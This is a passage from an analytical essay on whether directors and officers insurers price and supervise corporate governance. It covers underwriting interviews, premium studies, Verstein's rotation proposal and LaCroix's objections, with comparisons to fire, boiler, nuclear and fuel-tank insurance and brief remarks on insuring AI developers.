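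Adding these numbers together would be a mistake, because the last two concern the same outside rating and the article's footnotes cite the same underwriter for both. The most precise figures available on the price of poor governance therefore come largely from one person at one insurer. Most other insurers left more to the individual underwriter's discretion.

Finally, underwriters have to consider the competition. They know what the company paid last year, and brokers sometimes tell them what other insurers have quoted. An insurer that adds a large surcharge for poor governance will lose the customer if its competitors don't. Pressure to sell can even produce a discount. One broker said that when a certain insurer was behind on its sales target at the end of the month, it would give a difficult company "a really good deal".

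The insurers' actuaries, whose job is to make prices match losses, doubted that underwriters applied the same factors consistently over time. A senior actuary at a leading insurer said that a few experienced underwriters already had a price in mind for each large company, and often had an assistant enter the ratings that were supposed to explain it. An insurer would struggle to work out from such records how much it had charged for bad governance.

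Regulators would have learned even less from the detailed rating plans that insurers filed with the American states. Chubb's plan in California included adjustments for the quality of the board and management, but no underwriter in the study described starting from such a plan. Underwriters checked the price against the plan afterwards, if at all.

One anecdote gives the underwriters' judgment some support. A mathematician built a pricing model from the theory of stock options, asked underwriters what they would charge various companies, and found that their instinctive answers were often close to the model's. Because the model used volatility to predict losses, the match suggests that underwriters had a good sense of financial risk, but it is little evidence that they could judge character.

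### The market cycle

Insurance prices rise and fall in long swings. After heavy losses, insurers raise prices, offer lower limits and ask more questions. This is called a hard market. The high prices attract competitors, and in the soft market that follows, prices fall and underwriters become less demanding. Directors and officers insurance had hard markets in the mid-1980s and from 2001 to 2003. Baker and Griffith did their interviews soon afterwards, when prices had started to fall but underwriters had kept most of their stricter habits.

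Underwriters' attention to formal governance was quite new. One actuary didn't recall it coming up in discussions before 2002. It may also have been temporary. A broker said that underwriters had reacted strongly after Enron caught them off guard and, when asked, agreed that this had started to go away. An underwriter complained that anyone who asked a hard question now went to the back of the line. Baker and Griffith accept that their claim about governance would be weaker if underwriters stopped paying attention to it in the next soft market.

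The swings in price were also much larger than any adjustment for governance. Leader's Edge (2025), an insurance trade magazine, cites an index from the broker Aon on which prices rose by 148% between 2001 and 2003. Suppose a company paid $1 million in 2001, including a 20% surcharge for poor governance. Without the surcharge, it would have paid about $830,000. If it fixed every problem and lost the surcharge, but its premium otherwise rose with the index, it would have paid about $2.07 million in 2003. Its premium would have doubled even though its managers had done what the insurer wanted.

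### What the statistics add

The interviews describe what underwriters tried to do, but checking whether premiums really differed requires data on what companies paid. Canadian companies, unlike American ones, had to publish this data, and *The Directors' and Officers' Insurance Premium* (Core 2000) uses their filings from 1993 and 1994.

His main sample contained 110 companies. He took nine measures of governance, such as the share of outside directors on the board and whether the chief executive had been there when they were appointed, and six measures of business risk, such as size, profitability and a listing on an American stock exchange. He then estimated an equation of this form:

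*log(premium) = a + b × governance + c × business risk + d × (unexplained part of the limit) + error*

The last term before the error allows for companies that bought more or less cover than their other characteristics would predict. The logarithm means each factor changes the premium by a percentage rather than a fixed dollar amount.

Core found that companies paid higher premiums when insiders controlled more of the votes but owned less of the company's value, when the board had fewer outside directors, when more of those directors had joined under the current chief executive, and when top managers had employment contracts. He then combined all nine of his governance measures into one score. A company one standard deviation worse than average paid about 32% more than a similar company with an average score. If the scores follow a bell curve, roughly five in six companies are better governed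 than the one paying 32% more.

Worse-governed companies also bought higher limits, which accounts for part of the 32%. For the same limit, Core's coefficients imply a difference of about 23%, which is the better measure of what insurers charged for bad governance. Even that may be too high, because he weighted the nine measures by how well they explained premiums in these same companies. The score therefore probably fits his sample better than it would fit a new one.

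He also checked whether the premiums reflected anything that mattered to shareholders. Companies whose premiums were high for their business risk tended to pay their chief executives more than company size and performance would justify. This supports the idea that insurers noticed when managers had too much freedom.

The result is a little surprising because it comes from a period when, according to the actuary, nobody discussed formal governance. Underwriters may have responded to something related to governance instead. An underwriter who met a domineering chief executive, for example, might have raised the price without looking up who appointed the board. Canada may also have been different. The Canadian evidence is itself mixed, since researchers using another Canadian sample found no sign that well-governed companies paid less.

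The best American evidence comes from the Tillinghast surveys. *Accounting and litigation risk* (Cao and Narayanamoorthy, 2014) used the surveys from 2001 to 2004 and found that companies paid higher premiums if the quality of their reported earnings was low or if they had previously had to correct their accounts, even after allowing for other causes of lawsuits. The effect was stronger after Congress tightened the accounting rules in 2002 and for companies whose problems persisted.

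An earlier version of this research, *Accounting and Litigation Risk* (Cao and Narayanamoorthy 2005), is more discouraging about the rest of governance. It found "only limited evidence" that insurers priced the traditional measures, although accounting risk clearly affected premiums. This fits the interviews, in which underwriters said they cared most about internal controls and how a company recorded its sales. They mentioned takeover defenses, a favorite subject of governance scholars, only when asked.

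Other research suggests that insurers' prices track legal risk. In a study of Canadian companies, *On Lawsuits, Corporate Governance, and Directors' and Officers' Liability Insurance*, Stuart Gillan and Christine Panasian found that companies with higher premiums faced more lawsuits. In *Insurers and Lenders as Monitors During Securities Litigation* (2019), Dain Donelson and Christopher Yust found that insurers raised their rates after a suit began but before its outcome was known. They did so almost entirely in cases that later settled, so they seem able to tell serious cases from weak ones.

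Donelson and Yust call this "monitoring", but they mean that insurers follow the lawsuit and get information from the company and its lawyers. An insurer can do that without checking how the managers run the business, so their result does not contradict the interviews about supervision.

### Whether the difference in price changes conduct

These pricing studies show that some badly governed companies pay higher premiums, but not that any company improved its governance to lower them. A hypothetical example illustrates how strong the incentive might be.

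A hypothetical company worth $5 billion has a basic premium of $2 million a year for its directors and officers insurance. The underwriter's highest surcharge for a very poor board score, 20%, would add $400,000. The company is about to issue new shares that are really worth $500 million. If its managers raised the share price by 5% by exaggerating sales, the company would receive $525 million for those shares, and an executive who owns 0.4% of the company could sell that stake for $21 million instead of $20 million.

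 (If the $2 million is the total bill, the surcharge is about $333,000, and the comparison hardly changes.)

| | Yearly cost of the surcharge | Gain from the exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| The company | $400,000 | $25 million |
| An executive who owns 0.4% of it | $1,600 | $1 million |

The company's gain would cover more than sixty years of the surcharge. The executive bears only a tiny part of the surcharge, through shares in the company. Honest managers would have little reason to respond to it either. If better internal controls cost $1 million a year, the company saves money by keeping its bad controls and paying the surcharge.

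A more accurate premium would not help much. If weak controls double the risk of a shareholder class action from 2% to 4% a year, they raise the insurer's expected annual cost by 2% of the cost of a lawsuit. The average settlement in 2005 was about $24 million, and legal costs of a quarter of that bring the total to $30 million. An insurer with perfect information about the controls would therefore charge about $600,000 more. The premium is also fixed for the year, so it does not change when a manager decides to falsify the accounts, and it rises later only if someone finds out.

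A fall in its share price can hurt the company far more. Baker and Griffith cite research finding that companies lost almost 3% of their value on the day shareholders sued them for securities fraud. For this company, that would be about $150 million. Some of the fall may reflect the bad news behind the lawsuit, but the comparison supports LaCroix's view that managers have bigger worries than their insurance.

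If companies published their premiums, as Griffith proposes, investors could use the figures to identify badly governed companies and pay less for their shares. Core also thought that American shareholders would find the information useful. But publication may not be enough. *Three Insights From the Canadian D & O Insurance Market* reports that investors in Canada could have made money by trading on published premiums, which suggests that share prices did not fully reflect them.

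The same article finds that the best predictor of whether a company buys this insurance is whether it bought it the year before. Managers apparently do not reconsider the decision often. A price increase of a fifth is less likely to make them reform their company if they buy from habit.

There is more evidence that the insurance itself affects conduct, and most of it suggests that conduct gets worse. According to HKUST (2018), Zhihong Chen, Oliver Zhen Li and Hong Zou studied Canadian companies and concluded that this insurance lowers the quality of financial reporting and makes it easier for managers to take risks that do not benefit the company, and that investors then demand a higher return on its shares. Gillan and Panasian found more lawsuits at companies with more cover. Moral hazard would produce both results, but managers who expect trouble may also buy more insurance, and a large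 policy may attract lawyers who want to sue. Correlations alone cannot separate these explanations.

### Reconciling the article with the 2010 book

Baker and Griffith's interviews indicate that premiums varied a great deal with a company's size, industry and volatility, and to some extent with its governance. This fits the article, which says that insurers try to charge each company according to its risk. People often summarize *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct*, Baker and Griffith's book from the same research, as finding that premiums do not vary with risk, but the interviews do not support that summary.

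The research gives much better support to the narrower claim that price differences are probably too small to deter misconduct. Baker and Griffith had already suggested in the article that the premium might be too small a part of a large company's costs for anyone to care, and that good companies might pay too much while bad ones paid too little.

They also pointed out that settling within the policy limit narrows the differences in premiums. One company's misstatement might cost investors $60 million and another's $600 million. If both companies have $50 million of cover and settle for about that amount, the insurer has no reason to charge the second company much more for the extra harm. A premium can therefore match the insurer's losses quite well and still be a poor measure of the harm to investors.

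The article is evidence that insurers will look at an organization's culture when they have money at stake. But the doubts about deterrence suggest that this scrutiny may not accomplish much, and anyone who cites the article to argue that insurers would discipline AI developers needs to address those doubts.

### AI in directors and officers policies

Companies have recently begun to mislead investors by exaggerating what their AI can do, which lawyers call "AI washing". In March 2024 the SEC announced that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, had agreed to pay a total of $400,000 to settle cases over false claims about their use of AI. Shareholders have brought class actions over similar statements. Directors and officers insurers pay for those suits, so they have a reason to ask who checks a company's claims about AI before it publishes them.

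Insurers were not in a strong position to demand good answers. Woodruff Sawyer reported steady or falling retentions for the first half of 2025, which is typical of a soft market. The underwriter who complained about the previous soft market said that customers who were asked a hard question just went to another insurer.

An insurer can also refuse to cover the risk. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for several kinds of policy, including directors and officers insurance, that would remove coverage for claims connected with almost any use of AI or statement about it. This would restore some of the insured company's incentive to be careful, since it would have to pay for its own mistakes. But the exclusion would apply equally to a company that tests its statements about AI and one that makes them up. An insurer that uses it has no reason to find out whether a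 customer's statements are sound, and a customer that dislikes it can look for an insurer that doesn't use one.

A frontier AI developer going public would look risky by the standards underwriters described to Baker and Griffith. The underwriters were wary of fast growth and frequent acquisitions, and they asked whether a company relied on new or proven technology. One said that underwriters rarely offer a company going public the same coverage limits as a mature one. The developer might therefore pay a high premium, but the premium would reflect the danger to its investors. If the developer skipped safety tests and its share price rose, the insurer would probably have nothing to pay. Directors and officers policies also commonly exclude claims for bodily injury, so an accident that hurt strangers would cost the insurer money mainly if shareholders sued over the fall in the share price.

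## Finding the cause: why these insurers do not supervise companies

Directors and officers insurers lose money when their customers misbehave, so their failure to supervise those customers needs an explanation. The explanation helps predict whether other kinds of insurers would supervise their customers. If the obstacle is that managers resist supervision, a business run by its owners might accept it. But if insurers don't know which changes would prevent lawsuits, giving them more power over their customers would achieve little.

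Some of the proposed explanations contradict each other. Verstein thinks companies change insurers too rarely, while LaCroix thinks insurers compete too hard.

### Managers choose the policy and shareholders pay for it

Baker and Griffith attribute the lack of monitoring "at least in part" to an agency problem, the conflict of interest that arises when one person makes decisions with another person's money. Managers choose the insurer, but the premium comes out of the shareholders' profits. An insurer that demanded tighter accounting controls would inconvenience the managers, while most of the benefit would go to shareholders.

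Suppose one insurer charges $2 million for a policy with no conditions, and another charges $1.9 million for the same cover but requires the right to inspect the company's controls. An executive who owns 0.4% of the company would gain $400 from the cheaper policy, and few executives would accept an inspector for that amount.

Verstein cites a 2018 survey by the broker Willis Towers Watson in which directors and managers often required their company to have this insurance, while shareholders required it in fewer than 10% of cases. He also recounts, from Baker and Griffith's interviews, that in 2003 an insurer offered to review its customers and possibly improve their terms or prices in return. Both customers and brokers were extremely reluctant. The agency explanation predicts this reluctance, although busy people with nothing to hide might also turn down a review.

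The agency problem would also help explain why public companies buy so much of this insurance. If 100 companies each have a 2% chance a year of a lawsuit costing $30 million, together they can expect to lose $60 million a year. If each pays a premium of $800,000, which covers the insurer's expenses and profit as well as the claims, they spend $80 million to avoid that loss. An investor with shares in all 100 would be better off if none of them bought insurance, because the losses already average out across the portfolio.

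Directors can't spread their risk in this way. Verstein puts the average pay of independent directors of S&P 500 companies at about $300,000 a year, far less than a large settlement. Directors therefore have good reason to want Side A, which covers them personally, but Sides B and C pay the company.

Verstein mentions two respectable reasons for buying this coverage. It can keep a large settlement from pushing a company towards bankruptcy, and it can make the underlying business easier for investors to judge. A less respectable reason is that insurance spreads the cost of a lawsuit over several years of premiums, which protects managers' bonuses and jobs.

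None of these reasons explains why a company would buy more cover than it could need. Yet the Baldwin Group's 2025 survey found that companies often did, according to Insurance Insider US's *Companies may be over-insuring for D&O risk*. Baldwin was warning against purchases that bring brokers money, since brokers usually earn a percentage of the premium.

Shareholders don't need the insurance because they are diversified, but that alone cannot explain why these insurers don't supervise companies. Shareholders are just as well diversified against factory fires, and property insurers still inspect factories. If anything, they should care more about prevention than about the payout. They don't get that prevention because they don't choose the policy.

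The agency explanation, that managers don't buy supervision because they dislike it, is also incomplete. Managers presumably dislike the covenants in bank loans, but they accept them because banks won't lend without them. Their dislike of supervision keeps it out of their insurance only if another insurer will sell them a policy without it. If the explanation is right, supervision should be easier to sell to a business run by its owner, or when the insurer's demands, such as installing sprinklers, don't restrict executives' own conduct.

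### Verstein's theory of passive insurance

Verstein builds on the agency explanation with a theory of how an insurer can make money without supervising anyone. An active insurer finds out how risky each customer is, charges accordingly and tries to stop the risk from growing. A passive insurer does little of this and instead pays the claims, then recovers the money by charging the customer more in later years.

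In his example, a customer has a 5% chance each year of making a $20 million claim, so the fair premium is $1 million. An active insurer works out this risk and charges $1 million both before and after a claim, because it learns nothing new from an ordinary claim. A passive insurer charges $600,000 without investigating, which is the right price for a typical customer with a 3% risk. If the customer makes a claim in the first year, the passive insurer raises the premium to $1.02 million for the next twenty years. Over the 21 years, each insurer collects $21 million.

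A passive insurer saves the cost of investigating. It also has no reason to object if a company's risk rises from 5% to 8%, as long as the company stays and pays for the extra claims through higher premiums, because the insurer is then in effect lending the company money to settle its lawsuits.

This suits managers, because insurers leave them alone and raise the premium only later. By then, those responsible may have collected their bonuses and left. Shareholders can't easily object, because American companies don't have to publish what they pay for this insurance. Verstein calls the arrangement a relational contract, meaning an informal bargain that both sides keep because they expect to go on doing business together.

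Even a company that wanted to switch insurers would find it awkward. A new insurer knows less about the company than the current one does. The current insurer can match any quote it thinks is too high for the risk, so the new one tends to win the customers it has underpriced. Policies differ in their wording, which makes quotes hard to compare, and the broker has to assemble a new tower. Switching also complicates claims, because managers may do something wrong under one insurer, report a possible lawsuit under a second and settle it under a third. The contracts have to specify which insurer pays.

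Verstein relies heavily on Aon's figures, which show renewal rates of 93% to 96%. He also cites a survey in which 95% of buyers called a consistent relationship with their insurer a top priority, and just under a third said that competition among insurers had affected their price. In 2018, premiums rose by 2.9% for companies that stayed with their insurer and by 1.9% for those that switched. He reads the small difference as a sign of weak competition for customers. It could equally mean that competition had already brought the existing insurers' prices close to their rivals'.

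Verstein's remedy is to bar public companies from keeping the same insurer for more than five years. A company would then have to wait another five years before returning to that insurer. Congress would need to give the SEC the power to impose the rule. Verstein estimates that the rule would roughly quadruple turnover, since only about a quarter of companies now change insurers over five years.

The rule would give a passive insurer less time to recover its money after a claim. To recover $20 million, the insurer would have to charge $4 million a year with five years left, $9.1 million with two and $17.6 million with one. Managers would struggle to defend such a premium if an active insurer offered the same cover for $1 million. An insurer that expected to lose the customer would therefore have to price the risk properly from the start and try to reduce it. It could also be strict in the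 final year because it would have no renewal to lose.

Verstein's model is the American rule, in force since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, that the partner in charge of a company's audit must change every five years. He cites research in which this rotation made companies more likely to correct their accounts. He does not want the period between changes to be too short. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks and funds that made overnight loans hardly checked their borrowers, because the return on such a short loan would not cover the cost of checking.

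Managers might get around the rule by alternating between two lenient insurers. Verstein replies that the insurer would still have to recover the $20 million within five years. Even if it spread the increases as evenly as possible, it would have to raise the premium by 73% a year, from $1 million to about $9 million, with no new claim to justify it.

LaCroix criticized both the theory and the remedy in The D&O Diary's *A Critique of Requiring Mandatory D&O Insurer Rotation* (2020). He wrote that insurers judge their results across their whole portfolio of customers, whereas Verstein assumes they recover losses account by account. He also asked which insurers would have to leave. If every insurer in the tower did, a large company might find no replacements, and if only the primary insurer did, the excess insurers could keep their close relationships with the company. Some companies that have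 recently gone public can find only one willing insurer. A company with an unresolved claim also has a legitimate reason to stay, since an insurer that has lost its business has less reason to be helpful.

These practical objections are strong, but LaCroix is less convincing when he ridicules the idea of loyalty. Ten years earlier, he described something very close to Verstein's bargain in The D&O Diary. He wrote that some buyers feel loyal to an insurer that has treated them well over a claim, and even accept that it needs to recover the cost through higher premiums.

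The harder problem for Verstein is that customers may leave before paying all the higher premiums. If 95% of customers renew each year, only 36% remain after twenty years. The insurer in his example would on average collect about twelve of the twenty higher premiums, or $12.4 million instead of $20.4 million. Even that is optimistic, because a customer facing a higher premium after a claim has more reason than most to leave, and another passive insurer would initially charge it $600,000. The insurer would therefore lose about $8 million on such a claim, which should give it enough reason to care about preventing one.

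Loyal customers could also make prevention more profitable. If a company will keep paying a $1 million annual premium whatever happens, an insurer that cuts the company's expected claims from $1 million to $600,000 keeps $400,000 a year. Verstein's rule would end those gains after five years. His theory explains well why managers and insurers leave each other alone, but less well why an insurer would pass up savings from a customer that is unlikely to leave. It predicts that insurers will be more active in markets where customers switch easily.

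### Small shares of a large loss

An insurer may also have too little at stake in any one company. Suppose ten insurers each sell a $10 million policy, stacked to give a company $100 million of cover. The company has a 4% chance of a shareholder lawsuit each year. Half of such lawsuits cost $15 million, 30% cost $40 million and 20% cost $100 million. Regular checks on the company's accounting would halve the chance of a lawsuit and cost $300,000 a year. Ignoring the retention, the insurers would save these amounts in expected claims:

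| Policy | Part of the loss it covers | Expected saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | First $10 million | $200,000 |
| First excess | $10 million to $20 million | $150,000 |
| Second and third excess | $20 million to $40 million | $100,000 each |
| Fourth to ninth excess | $40 million to $100 million | $40,000 each |
| All ten | First $100 million | $790,000 |

A single insurer carrying the whole risk would pay for the checks and come out $490,000 ahead, but the primary insurer would lose $100,000 a year if it paid for them alone. The ten insurers could share the cost, but each would do better if the other nine paid, and they would have to agree on what to check and whom to send.

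Towers are normal in this market, so divided stakes are a real problem, but it is hard to say how much of the lack of supervision they explain. If they were the main obstacle, small companies with a single policy should get more supervision, because one insurer bears the entire insured loss. Yet participants in Baker and Griffith's research, which Verstein quotes, unanimously said that insurers offered no real loss prevention. The comparison is imperfect, because a small policy also leaves less money to spend on prevention. In the example, a company with only the primary policy would still not be worth checking.

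Dividing the risk among several insurers weakens the incentive to prevent losses most when the losses are rare and enormous. When most claims are modest, the primary insurer pays nearly all of them and would keep nearly all the savings from prevention. Any commercial insurance with very high limits should have the same weakness, unless the insurers pool their money for prevention.

### Competition for the customer

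Even an insurer that carried the whole risk might not keep the benefit of reducing it. Suppose it expects to pay $1 million a year in claims for a customer, and spends $300,000 once on an improvement that permanently lowers this to $800,000. If the insurer kept all the savings, it would recover the $300,000 in eighteen months. It keeps the first year's $200,000 because the premium is already fixed, but at renewal a rival that has spent nothing can base its quote on the lower figure. The first insurer then loses $100,000 overall, whether it matches the quote or loses the customer.

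The high renewal rates count only partly against this explanation. If the customer had a 95% chance of renewing each year at the old price, the insurer could expect to save about $900,000 over five years. But renewal rates don't show what the insurer had to offer to keep the customer, and the insurer may have given up those savings to do so.

A rival insurer must also be able to see the improvement. It can easily confirm that a company has hired a new auditor, but may not notice that bad news now reaches the chief executive sooner. When the improvement is visible and the premium falls, the customer keeps the savings and so has its own reason to pay for the work. If it still refuses, either its managers don't care about the savings or they doubt the savings exist.

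LaCroix faced price competition even before his customers improved. His loss prevention program raised his costs, but he couldn't pass them on, and as a newcomer he often had to charge less than his rivals.

LaCroix's first reason, in his 2006 reply to Baker and Griffith in The D&O Diary, was that "Everybody Has to Do It or Nobody Can Do It". Buyers want a quick and simple purchase, so if one insurer offers similar cover without conditions, the others cannot impose them. He also argued that prices were too competitive for an insurer to offer a noticeable discount for good governance. These problems are worse in a soft market, where an underwriter who asks hard questions loses the business.

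Verstein replies that fierce competition should make insurers desperate to reduce their claims, so they can protect their profits or offer lower prices. This argument holds if prevention saves more than it costs, which LaCroix came to doubt.

Hard markets provide a rough test of whether competition is the cause, because buyers then have fewer insurers to turn to. LaCroix named 2002 and 2003 as the exception to almost twenty years of very competitive pricing, but the attempt to sell governance reviews in 2003 still met resistance. By August 2020, according to The D&O Diary, the market was hard again and many insurers were refusing new business. LaCroix still agreed with Verstein that insurers did not require loss prevention.

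The soft market therefore explains lax underwriting better than it explains the absence of supervision. But a hard market is a limited test, because it may last only two or three years, and an insurer might not want to hire inspectors it would have to dismiss when prices fell. Similar price competition should occur wherever companies buy liability insurance a year at a time and can choose among several insurers.

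### What an insurer could usefully demand

LaCroix's other reasons, which he gave in The D&O Diary in 2006, concerned the service itself. Many companies distrust their insurers, and some of their lawyers saw the advice as competition for their own work or as a trick that would let the insurer refuse a claim later. People who can advise senior executives are expensive, and the heads of insurance companies, who mostly came from simpler lines of insurance with many more policies, had little patience with the cost. Good governance is also a less certain protection than a sprinkler system, because a company can do everything right and still get sued.

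By 2020 this uncertainty had become his main explanation. He argued in The D&O Diary that insurers don't require loss prevention because they don't believe they know which measures would justify the expense. Lawyers increasingly sued after an event such as a plane crash, wildfire or data breach had lowered a company's share price, and careful financial reporting does little to prevent those suits. He expected any program to prevent derivative suits to address the last big loss rather than the next, and doubted that boards would give insurers enough access to do better.

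Verstein finds it implausible that underwriters can recognize trouble in an applicant but have no useful advice once the company becomes a customer. Insurers see lawsuits across many companies and know about cases that settle before anyone files a complaint, which made up 7.7% of securities settlements in one count. They have also learned more unusual businesses, such as filmmaking. When Nicole Kidman was cast in *Cold Mountain*, the insurers worried about her knee, so she agreed to wear a support bandage and the producers agreed to use a double for anything that might strain it.

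Predicting a lawsuit is easier than preventing one. An insurer can select customers by age, as LaCroix did, but it can't change a company's age. Companies with more independent directors may have fewer lawsuits because they were better run to begin with, in which case adding another director would not help. By contrast, the way strain injures a knee is well understood. Verstein himself quotes a similar explanation, which he credits to Baker and Griffith. Advice about fire applies to many buildings, but the ways a particular company could avoid lawsuits are specific to that company and costly for an insurer to learn.

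Insurers' ignorance about governance doesn't fully explain why they don't supervise companies. Insurers can ask new customers whether they know of anything likely to lead to a claim. Asking again at renewal would cost almost nothing, but they only sometimes do. LaCroix considers the question improper at renewal because the insurer excludes from cover whatever the customer discloses, and a customer who renews expects continuous cover. Verstein points out that this is a reason to protect the relationship with the customer, which has nothing to do with what insurers know about governance.

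Legal fees are better evidence. Other liability insurers routinely choose lawyers and control their bills, so the skill exists. Yet Greene (2025), a lawyer who defends companies in shareholder suits, was still urging directors and officers insurers and brokers to become more involved, starting with the choice of lawyer. He pointed out that they deal with these cases repeatedly, while relatively few companies have ever faced one. Greene has a professional interest in how companies choose their lawyers, but Baker and Griffith found the same problem. Managers' wish to run their own defense explains insurers' limited involvement better than a lack of expertise does.

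The same uncertainty should discourage supervision in other kinds of insurance where nobody has measured which precautions work and claims are too rare for insurers to find out. It should matter much less where engineers can test a safeguard before an accident.

### Which causes would recur in other insurance

The best-supported explanation is that managers don't want supervision, competing insurers will cover them without it, and there is real doubt about how many lawsuits it would prevent. Only some of these causes are specific to corporate governance.

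| Cause | Peculiar to corporate governance? | Where else to expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Managers use shareholders' money to buy protection for their own conduct | Largely | Other cover that protects the people who choose it |
| Diversified shareholders have little need for the cover | No, but it prevents supervision only when managers choose badly for them | Most insurance bought by public companies |
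| Changing insurers is awkward | Partly | Cover with negotiated wording and claims that take years to settle |
| Each insurer in a tower has a small stake | No | Any line with very high limits |
| Rivals benefit from the improvement | No | Annual policies and lasting improvements |
| Buyers avoid insurers that ask hard questions | No | Any competitive line, especially in a soft market |
| Insurers don't know what to require | Partly | Risks that depend on judgment and culture, with few claims to learn from |

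The recurring causes don't all have the same solution. If every insurer had to impose the same conditions, customers couldn't avoid them by switching insurers, so no insurer would lose business by imposing them. Insurers could also share the cost of inspections. But they would still need to learn which conditions prevent harm, and a rule that made everyone adopt the wrong ones would only raise the price of insurance.

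## Comparing with industries where insurers reduced accidents

Unlike directors and officers insurers, insurers in several other industries try to reduce the risks they cover. They send engineers to inspect factories, refuse to cover old fuel tanks, and have told towns to dismiss police officers. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue describe many such practices in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). They argue that private insurers can replace or add to government safety regulation, and sometimes do the job better than the government.

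An insurer can inspect a great deal without preventing any accidents, so judging the argument requires knowing whether accidents fell and whether the insurer caused the decline.

### Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument

Ben-Shahar and Logue start with what insurers know about risk. In their version for the Cato Institute, they point out that an insurer that misjudges a risk loses profits and may eventually go out of business, while a government agency loses no money when it sets a bad safety standard. Insurers also see claims from many customers and pool their data, so they often know better than the customer how much a precaution is worth.

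They expect competition to encourage safety. Suppose a $100 alarm prevents $300 of expected losses. An insurer can require the alarm and cut the premium by $200, which leaves both the customer and the insurer $100 better off. Competition worked against LaCroix's loss prevention program, but the program's benefits were much less certain than an alarm's.

An insurer can also be more flexible than a regulator. A regulator usually either requires sprinklers or doesn't, but an insurer can quote one price with sprinklers and another without, so the owners who can install them cheaply will. And where the law requires only "reasonable care," an insurer can specify which lock or valve to install.

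Some precautions also protect other people's property. Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps the police find stolen cars, discourages thieves from stealing any car that might contain one. An owner who thinks only of their own car has too little reason to buy it. Ben-Shahar and Logue report that insurers often gave a 20% discount to owners who bought it.

Ben-Shahar and Logue do not claim that insurers always do better than governments, writing that "the profit motive is not a panacea." Tom Baker, Griffith's co-author, also thinks insurers in other lines can act as regulators. In *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, Baker and Swedloff list seven ways insurers do this, including research and work with public regulators.

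Most of Ben-Shahar and Logue's examples describe what insurers do without measuring the results. But they do cite evidence about workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for injuries at work. This evidence suggests that workplaces, especially at larger firms, became safer when insurers tied premiums to past injuries.

### Factory fires and steam boilers

A dispute over price helped shape American factory insurance. Zachariah Allen, who owned a textile mill in Rhode Island, spent money on fire protection and asked his insurer for a lower premium. The insurer, which charged good and bad mills the same rate, refused. In 1835 Allen and other mill owners founded a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders.

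The factory mutuals that grew from this beginning chose their members carefully, inspected the members' mills, and returned any premium not spent on claims and expenses. Mill owners therefore paid for one another's fires and shared the savings when there were fewer fires. The mutuals later tested automatic sprinklers and pressed their members to install them. Their successor, FM, is still a mutual, and its engineers still inspect customers' buildings.

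The best-known boiler insurer, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, had different owners. Investors founded it in 1866, when boilers often exploded and killed the people working near them. Its inspectors looked for corrosion, cracks and faulty safety valves, and the company would not insure a boiler that failed inspection. Much of the premium paid for the inspection. Customers were buying an engineer's opinion from a company that would lose money if the engineer was wrong. Baker and Griffith had hoped to find this kind of credible advice in directors and officers insurance.

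These insurers could measure what affected their losses. An inspector can see whether a sprinkler valve is open and measure how thin a boiler plate has become. An engineer can test sprinklers by lighting fires under them, so the insurer can learn which design works without waiting for fires in its customers' factories.

The statistical evidence that insurers reduced boiler explosions is much weaker than the engineering evidence. Explosions became rarer, but boilers also improved and governments began to regulate them. Massachusetts adopted statewide boiler rules in 1907, after an explosion at a shoe factory killed 58 people, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code in 1915. Many states also let insurers' employees carry out legally required inspections, so insurers' work is hard to separate from regulators'.

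The mutuals' low losses don't prove that inspections prevented fires either, because the mutuals turned dangerous mills away. If the ten safest mills leave an ordinary insurer and form a mutual, it will have few fires even if its inspectors achieve nothing. But looking only at members could understate what the mutuals accomplished. According to the Cato Institute article, insurers developed many of the fire standards that builders, courts and lawmakers later adopted, and those standards protect uninsured buildings too.

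A mill owner also had strong reasons to prevent fires, since a fire would stop production and might kill his workers, but he lacked the knowledge to do it. Insurers could supply that knowledge. Trout calls this benefit of insurance a "specialization effect", in which the customer pays an expert to do something the expert does better. An insurer can more easily sell advice to an owner who wants it than restrain a manager who would prefer to be left alone.

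### Nuclear power

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear operators to carry liability insurance. They buy the first layer from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool through which ordinary insurance companies share the risk. This layer has been $500 million per site since 2024. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country must contribute up to roughly $160 million for each of its reactors. The law caps the industry's total liability at about the combined total of the first layer and these contributions, around $16 billion.

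ANI's engineers visit the plants and recommend improvements, and ANI adjusts each plant's premium based on its safety performance. The operators own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to the plants and the cost of replacement power during long shutdowns.

US nuclear utilities set up their own insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. That same year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced people from other plants to review how each plant is run. INPO gives the plant a confidential grade, and NEIL considers the grades when it sets premiums.

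Shavell used the training of reactor operators as his example of care that an insurer would struggle to observe. INPO's reviewers do examine training, supervision and whether staff report problems, and they are qualified to judge because they do the same work at other plants. The companies that run the plants have a strong reason to let them in, because an accident at one plant could leave all the others with a large bill and a hostile public.

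Unplanned reactor shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, became much rarer in the decades after Three Mile Island. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules in the same period. The commission licenses plants, keeps inspectors at each one, and can order a plant to shut down. Every commercial plant had both a public regulator and insurers, so comparing plants can't separate the effects of the two. Private insurers had covered reactors since the late 1950s, and that did not prevent the accident in 1979.

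Serious reactor accidents are too rare to show whether insurers reduced the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 reactors each have a 1 in 5,000 chance of a serious accident every year. There would be a 45% chance that none would have one in 40 years. If insurers halved the risk, that chance would rise to 67%. Forty years without an accident would therefore be only weak evidence that insurers had made reactors safer.

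The nuclear industry shows that insurers, a mutual, peer reviewers and a government agency can supervise the same plants, but it is weak evidence that insurers could do the agency's job alone.

### Underground fuel tanks

Gas stations provide much better measurements. They store fuel in underground tanks, which can corrode and leak into drinking water. Federal rules issued in 1988 required station owners to show that they could pay for cleanups and for harm to other people. Owners could do this by buying at least $1 million of private insurance or joining a state fund that offered similar cover.

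Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that in effect sold insurance at a flat premium. An owner typically paid $100 a year for each tank, whatever its age or condition, and a gasoline tax supplied most of the funds' money.

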